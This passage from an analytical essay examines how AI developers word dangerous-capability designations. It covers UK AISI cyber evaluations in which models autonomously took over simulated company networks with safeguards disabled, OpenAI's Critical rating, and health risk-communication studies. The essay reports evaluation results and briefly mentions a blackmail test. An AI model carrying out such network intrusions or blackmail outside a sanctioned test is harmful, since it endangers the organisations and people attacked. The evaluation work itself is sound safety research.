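The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, soon published its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment.

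These results confirmed part of Anthropic's warning. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. With only three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could also be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

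Later tests strengthened the case for the designations. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones six times in ten and Cooling Tower three times in ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times in ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, in AISI's view, this suggested the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. That weakens any suspicion that Anthropic had invented a special capability for its own product, but it also makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional than the restricted release implied.

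### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for cybersecurity, much as Anthropic had written about Opus 4. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

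This time the doubt did not last long. In September, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI said that in its tests, the model had found two previously unknown software flaws by itself and taken control of a well-protected operating system. The tests showed the model doing the kind of thing the threshold describes, whereas OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High without definitive evidence.

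Outside testers also found a sharp improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite.

AISI then ran a more demanding test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI wrote that the results "highlight a rapid advance in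 cyber capability since April 2026".

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. This implies a true success rate of at least about 74% under those conditions, at 95% confidence. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so the five hours in the first headline cannot be the typical time.

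| Simulation | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
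| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zorz also lists AISI's caveats. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. It was small and lacked the cloud services that most organisations use, and one of its usual protections was off because that protection did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

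The result fits the second part of OpenAI's definition fairly well. The models received only a goal and did original security research to reach it. It is less clear whether a network with a setup error and no one defending it counts as well protected. Zero Energy is strong evidence for the rating, but a test with active defenders would be stronger.

### Does a confirmed cyber warning support the biology designations?

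These results weaken the broadest version of the marketing charge, that developers' warnings about dangerous capabilities are baseless, because a government body with no models to sell tested for the capability and found it. Critics can still argue that the companies exploited their warnings, but they must now accept that at least some of the warnings described a real capability.

Zero Energy does not establish that the 2025 biology warnings were right as well. It tested OpenAI models from late 2026, so it is not direct evidence of what an Anthropic model could do in May 2025. AISI also measured what the models could do alone and not how much they could help a human attacker, which was the whole concern in biology. A model can attack a computer network directly, but in biology a person has to do the laboratory work, and the novices in the trial mostly failed at it. OpenAI also had demonstrations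 to support its cyber rating by September 2026, whereas Anthropic had based its biology warnings only on being unable to rule the danger out.

A confirmed warning makes a developer somewhat more credible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to warn only with good reason or to warn regardless of the evidence. Suppose warnings with good reason prove right 30% of the time, because the developer warns even when unsure, and warnings made regardless of the evidence prove right 5% of the time. The reader should then give the developer's first warning a 17.5% chance of being right. If it is right, the chance that the developer warns only with good reason rises from 50% to about 86% (0.30/0.35), and the chance that its next warning is right rises to about 26%.

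On these assumptions, more confirmed warnings would raise that figure towards 30% but never above it. The warning would still be more likely wrong than right even if the reader fully trusted the developer's honesty. The increase would be even smaller if the confirmed warning came from a different company or concerned a different field.

Sceptics would make the same mistake in reverse if they used the laboratory trial to dismiss warnings in other fields. Hong and colleagues published the trial's null result in February 2026. AISI's tests supported the next warning from an AI company, made in April about Mythos Preview, though the null result may have looked like a good reason to discount it.

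## What wording would be harder to misread?

Most of the later tests came too late to help people who read about the designations in 2025. These readers had to rely on the developers' wording and the press's interpretation of it. Researchers have run experiments on how people understand warnings in other fields, mainly health, but nobody appears to have published one on AI safety designations. Applying the results to AI therefore involves some guesswork.

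### Do precautions make people more worried?

The closest parallel is with mobile phones. Scientists have not established that radiation from phones and their masts causes harm below the legal limits, but they cannot rule it out, and some governments take extra precautions. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, Wiedemann and Schütz (2005) tested whether hearing about such precautions reassures people.

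In the first experiment, 246 people, mostly young, read a short text saying that an international commission considered the current exposure limits adequate. Some versions also mentioned a precaution, such as Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in places where people spend long periods. Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a seven-point scale. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened than those who hadn't (p = 0.009 for the overall difference between groups).

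Some versions also said that scientists disagreed about whether the current protection was sufficient. This statement had no detectable effect in this experiment or in a second one with 84 people. In the second experiment, the precaution was to consult residents about where to put masts. Mentioning this precaution did not significantly change how threatened people felt, but it lowered their trust that the authorities were protecting public health.

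Participants thus reacted to the precautions but not to the uncertainty that prompted them. Wiedemann and Schütz found this surprising and suggested their sentence about uncertainty might have been too weak. If people read AI announcements the same way, news that a company has added its strictest safeguards so far will suggest danger whatever the caveat. But the parallel is loose, because the sentence in the experiment hinted at danger, while Anthropic's caveat warned readers against assuming it.

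Later studies found weaker effects. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar experiment with 3,902 students in nine countries. It found only partial support for the idea that precautions increase perceived risk, and none for the idea that they reduce it. *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies* (Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann, 2019) combined the available experiments and estimated that information about precautions raised perceived risk by 0.16 standard deviations for phones and 0.17 for masts. An increase of that size would move an average person's perceived risk to about the 57th percentile of people who had not read about precautions.

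The type of precaution may also matter. In *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 1,448 participants in Germany and Greece advice on reducing their own exposure. This raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany. The researchers suspect that advice people can act on makes them feel more in control, while precautions taken by an authority may make them feel dependent on other people's decisions. AI safeguards are the second kind of precaution, because the public can do nothing about a classifier or a security control. The older, more worrying experiments are therefore probably the better guide.

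Explaining what "precaution" means may not reassure readers. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, tested this with 2,169 people. One group read basic information, another also read practical advice, and a third read both plus an explanation that prevention deals with known risks and precaution with unproven ones. Average worry on a seven-point scale was 3.31 in the first group, 3.44 in the second and 3.61 in the third, and only the difference between the first and third was statistically significant. The explanation did not increase trust.

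The researchers could not tell why the explanation failed. People who received it had more to read and may have taken the length as a sign that the problem was serious. The effect was small, but it is a reason to doubt that Anthropic could have prevented the misreading by adding a paragraph on the theory of precaution, and a shorter announcement might do better.

### Do caveats reach the news?

Most people see a press report rather than the original announcement. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the paper, and found exaggeration in 33% to 40% of the press releases, depending on the type of claim.

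| Type of exaggeration | News stories exaggerated when the press release was | News stories exaggerated when it was not | Exaggerated releases that got coverage | Other releases that got coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 59% | 52% |
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 57% | 50% |
| Applying animal research to humans | 86% | 10% | 50% | 43% |

So reporters mostly repeated exaggerations that universities had already made. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) found a similar association in press releases from 2014 and 2015. Exaggerated releases were slightly more likely to get coverage in all three of Sumner's comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

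Including a caveat in a press release does not seem to make news coverage less likely. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 996 press releases, including some from scientific journals, and 1,250 news stories. Among releases that made claims about causes, 63% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 47% of those without. For releases that gave advice, the figures were 48% and 56%, a difference that could easily be chance. When a release included a caveat about a cause, 46% of the resulting stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not.

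But that means more than half of the stories left the caveat out. Coverage of Claude Opus 4 was similar, at least in the fifteen articles compared earlier, eight of which kept Anthropic's caveat.

These studies show only a correlation between cautious press releases and cautious news. To test whether one causes the other, Adams, Challenger and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nine British press offices and 312 press releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019). Just before publication, they suggested changes to some releases, either to match the main claims to the strength of the evidence or to add a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The press offices could refuse, and they rejected 45 of the 111 proposed sentences.

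The suggestions increased the share of news headlines that matched the evidence from 52% to 56%. Caveats appeared in 15% of stories instead of 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither change noticeably reduced coverage. The trial probably underestimated the benefit, because many releases in the control group were already cautious. When the researchers compared releases by their actual wording, 60% of headlines matched the evidence if the release did, compared with 32% if it did not. This comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the releases could explain part of the gap.

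University press offices may already be improving. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reported fewer unsupported claims about causes after the earlier research came out.

AI developers have even less reason to fear that caution will reduce their coverage. A minor health study is one of hundreds that reporters could cover, but they will cover a new model from Anthropic or OpenAI even if the announcement is cautious. But these companies have less control over the story than a university does, because reporters also use interviews, social media posts and system cards of more than a hundred pages. A careless post by an employee can therefore mislead reporters even if the announcement is careful.

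### How readers understand "may" and "can"

Headlines have little room for a caveat, so a single verb often has to express the uncertainty. In four experiments, the psychologist Rachel Adams and her colleagues asked people to judge how strongly different headlines claimed that one thing caused another. According to The Psychologist, readers sorted the phrases into three broad groups. The strongest was a plain statement that something "makes" a difference, followed by "can make". Readers treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and much weaker, no stronger than a statement that two things are associated.

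Journalists' style guides treat "may" as stronger than "might" or "could", but readers in these experiments did not notice the distinction. The choice between "may help a novice" and "could help a novice" therefore probably doesn't matter, but changing "may" to "can" makes the claim much stronger. Fortune's headline said that ChatGPT Agent "has the ability" to aid bioweapon development, which is similar to saying that it "can".

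Readers can infer a stronger claim than the wording makes. Gershman and Ullman (2023) found in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* that people who read that one thing "is associated with an increased risk" of another tended to infer that the first caused the second.

TIME's phrase "might be capable" can mean either that the model's ability is unproven or that the model has an ability someone might use. "We do not know whether the model can help" is longer but has only one meaning. The headline experiments did not test this ambiguity.

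Boehmert and colleagues concluded that people's prior perception of a risk influences how they interpret words that express uncertainty. A reader who already fears AI may therefore take "cannot rule out" as an admission, while one who does not may take it as salesmanship.

### Lessons from cancer and asteroid ratings

A developer could also replace or supplement its labels with a scale. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, groups substances and activities by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Group 1 contains established causes, Group 2A probable causes, Group 2B possible causes, and Group 3 substances and activities that the agency cannot classify.

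In a 2013 monograph, IARC put radiation from mobile phones in Group 2B. As Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues explain, the agency uses this group when a causal link is credible but chance, bias or some other factor might account for the findings. This is close to what Anthropic meant about Claude Opus 4.

IARC's groups reflect how confident the agency is that something causes cancer, not how dangerous it is. In 2015, the agency put processed meat in Group 1, which also contains tobacco and asbestos, and some headlines compared bacon with cigarettes. Estimates the agency cited at the time attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco.

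Unlike ASL-3, a similar scale for AI would have distinguished Claude Opus 4 in 2025 from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic judged in September 2026 to have the dangerous capability. But readers would probably still take the top grade as a measure of danger, so a developer would also have to state how much harm it feared.

The comparison with IARC also fails because an AI developer is less independent. IARC convenes outside scientists to review published research and leaves governments to decide how to respond. An AI developer runs many tests itself, keeps some results secret, decides what they mean and then sells the product. Its grades would be less credible than IARC's, even if both used the same definitions.

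Astronomers use the Torino scale to rate newly discovered asteroids from 0 to 10 by their chance of hitting the Earth and the damage they would do. The original 1999 version labelled levels 2 to 4 "events meriting concern". In December 2004, the asteroid Apophis reached level 4, the highest rating so far. Further observations then ruled out an impact in 2029.

In 2005, astronomers rewrote the descriptions on the Torino scale, which rates the hazard from asteroids and comets. Levels 2 to 4 now cover objects "meriting attention by astronomers", and level 1, previously for events meriting careful monitoring, became "normal". The descriptions of all four levels add that new observations will most likely reduce the rating to 0. Readers can tell from the new wording who needs to respond and what will probably happen next, which they could not tell from the label ASL-3.

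The revised wording has not prevented alarming coverage. Early in 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale and made headlines around the world as its estimated chance of hitting the Earth rose to about 3%. Within weeks, new observations reduced that estimate to almost zero. The old wording might have caused more alarm, but there is no way to test that.

AI developers could copy the style of the revised scale, but not its assurance that further observations will most likely remove the concern. Astronomers can calculate the probability of an impact from an asteroid's orbit, other observatories can check it, and most early alarms disappear as the measurements improve. Anthropic had no comparable calculation for Claude Opus 4 and no history of earlier alarms disappearing, so it would have been guessing if it had written that further tests would most likely clear the model.

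### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic has since changed how it presents such decisions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists capability thresholds in one column of a table and the company's planned protections in another. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must set out the evidence about what the models can do, describe the safeguards, assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

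This format separates evidence from decisions much better than the old labels did. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rival models pose a similar one. A reader should therefore be able to learn from one part of the report that a model is under strict safeguards, and from another how dangerous Anthropic believes it is.

But the rule connecting the evidence to the decision has become vaguer. Anthropic says it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. Anthropic hopes to make outside review normal, but requires it only when a report both covers models that could dramatically speed up important research and leaves out information that a safety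 researcher would need.

The first Risk Report, also from February 2026, used the new format. In it, Anthropic wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed by Opus 4" and its more advanced models. It gave specific reasons, such as not knowing how skilled attackers would be and having to test substitutes for the dangerous tasks. This explained its doubts more clearly than the original announcement had, but it came nine months later and appeared on page 68.

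Anthropic also disclosed that, since launching Claude Opus 4, it had required ASL-3 safeguards for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, as judged by automated tests. It reserved expensive trials with human participants for less capable models that might qualify for ASL-2. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, but it made a precaution taken for one model the standard for its successors. An ASL-3 label on a later model may show only that the model is at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic never settled whether Claude Opus 4 itself needed ASL-3.

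Other parts of the report also mix evidence with decisions. The main table of results has one column for Claude Opus 4.6, marked "ASL-3", and one for Claude Sonnet 4, marked "ASL-2", so the reader sees each decision before the evidence for it. The first result under Claude Opus 4.6 is the 2.53× uplift from the planning trial. According to a note in the same cell, Anthropic measured this with Claude Opus 4 and did not repeat the trial. The table also labels 2.8× the "ASL-3 threshold", although that figure was originally a cutoff for interpreting one trial.

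The old ambiguity also remains in the headings. Anthropic accurately introduces one category as "Models with ASL-3 protections", but a few pages later it has a section on "ASL-3 models", which is only two words shorter.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic faced a similar wording problem in November 2026 over AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 of its policy set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), effective from 2 April, counted the threshold as met if Anthropic's models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The acceleration counts if Anthropic can "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, and if automation could plausibly explain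 much of the increase.

The word "or" allows the company to announce that it has met the threshold whether it has measured the acceleration or is only forecasting it. In an amended share prospectus filed on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

That sentence separates evidence from decision better than anything in the 2025 announcements. Readers learn that the company has made a forecast and has not found that an existing model can do the work. But "met" is a poor word for a threshold that depends on a forecast, because people usually say a standard has been met after someone has checked. A reporter who shortened the sentence to "Anthropic has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research" would quote the company correctly but omit the most important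 part, which is that the claim rests on a forecast.

Anthropic also did not say how much weight it gave to "our overall rate of progress", which is partly an observation, compared with its forecast. A clearer statement would have begun with the expectation, for instance "We expect future models to double the pace of our research, so we are applying the rules for that threshold now". It would also have given a date by which Anthropic expected this and a measurement that would show the forecast was wrong.

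### A rewrite of the Claude Opus 4 announcement

The following 95-word version uses the results of Anthropic's planning trial and the rule in its May 2025 policy, but the promises in its last sentence are invented.

> We do not know whether Claude Opus 4 can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In a small planning trial, people using it scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people using only the internet, but every plan contained critical failures. Our policy requires stricter safeguards unless we can show that a model falls well short of providing significant help. We could not show this, so we have added the safeguards. We will report again within a year, and will remove the safeguards if laboratory trials show that the model gives novices little help.

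The rewrite begins with what Anthropic does not know, because a reporter with room for only one sentence will often quote the first. It uses "we do not know whether" because "may" and "could" are ambiguous. It leaves out the name ASL-3 because a reader who sees a number will look for a scale. A longer document could give the name later for people who need to look up the rule.

It also gives the two average scores instead of the 2.53× uplift. Someone who sees only the ratio might think the model makes an attack two and a half times as likely. The scores show that the trial measured the quality of written plans, and the critical failures show that even the better plans were flawed. "Small" is a poor substitute for the trial's margins of error, but including them would have taken another sentence.

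The rewrite leaves out the virology tasks, on which the model did worryingly well, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's threshold also covered. Anthropic would have needed to include both in a longer statement.

The last sentence would have been hard to act on. The results of the large laboratory trial that Anthropic co-sponsored came out within the promised year, but they were too uncertain to settle the question. Anthropic would have had to report that it still did not know, but readers would at least have learned why the safeguards remained.

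A developer could test such a text before using it by showing the original announcement to half of a group of volunteers and the rewrite to the other half. It would then ask everyone whether the company had found that the model could help a novice make a weapon. If the original misled 50% of readers and the rewrite 40% (hypothetical figures), an experiment with about 385 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An online survey of that size is cheap compared with the biological tests.

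### What the rewrite could not prevent

A headline writer could still use only the trial result. "People plan bioweapons better with Anthropic's new AI" would fairly summarize one sentence of the announcement but leave most readers thinking the model was dangerous. The health studies suggest that many reporters would drop the caveat even from a well-written announcement, and the mobile phone experiments suggest that some readers would infer danger from the safeguards alone.

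The rewrite would also have done little to prevent the claim that Anthropic added the safeguards because of blackmail, since the original announcement already said the safeguards were about weapons. Anthropic might have reduced this confusion by publishing the weapons tests and the blackmail test separately, or by stating at the start of the system card that the two were unrelated.

Better wording also would not satisfy people who think the warning was marketing. Reporting that users scored 63% instead of 25% could sound even more like an advertisement than saying that Anthropic could not rule out a risk. The promise to report again would give sceptics something to check, but only a year later. A company that had invented its concern could publish the same 95 words, so outsiders would have to examine the trial itself to learn whether the concern was real.
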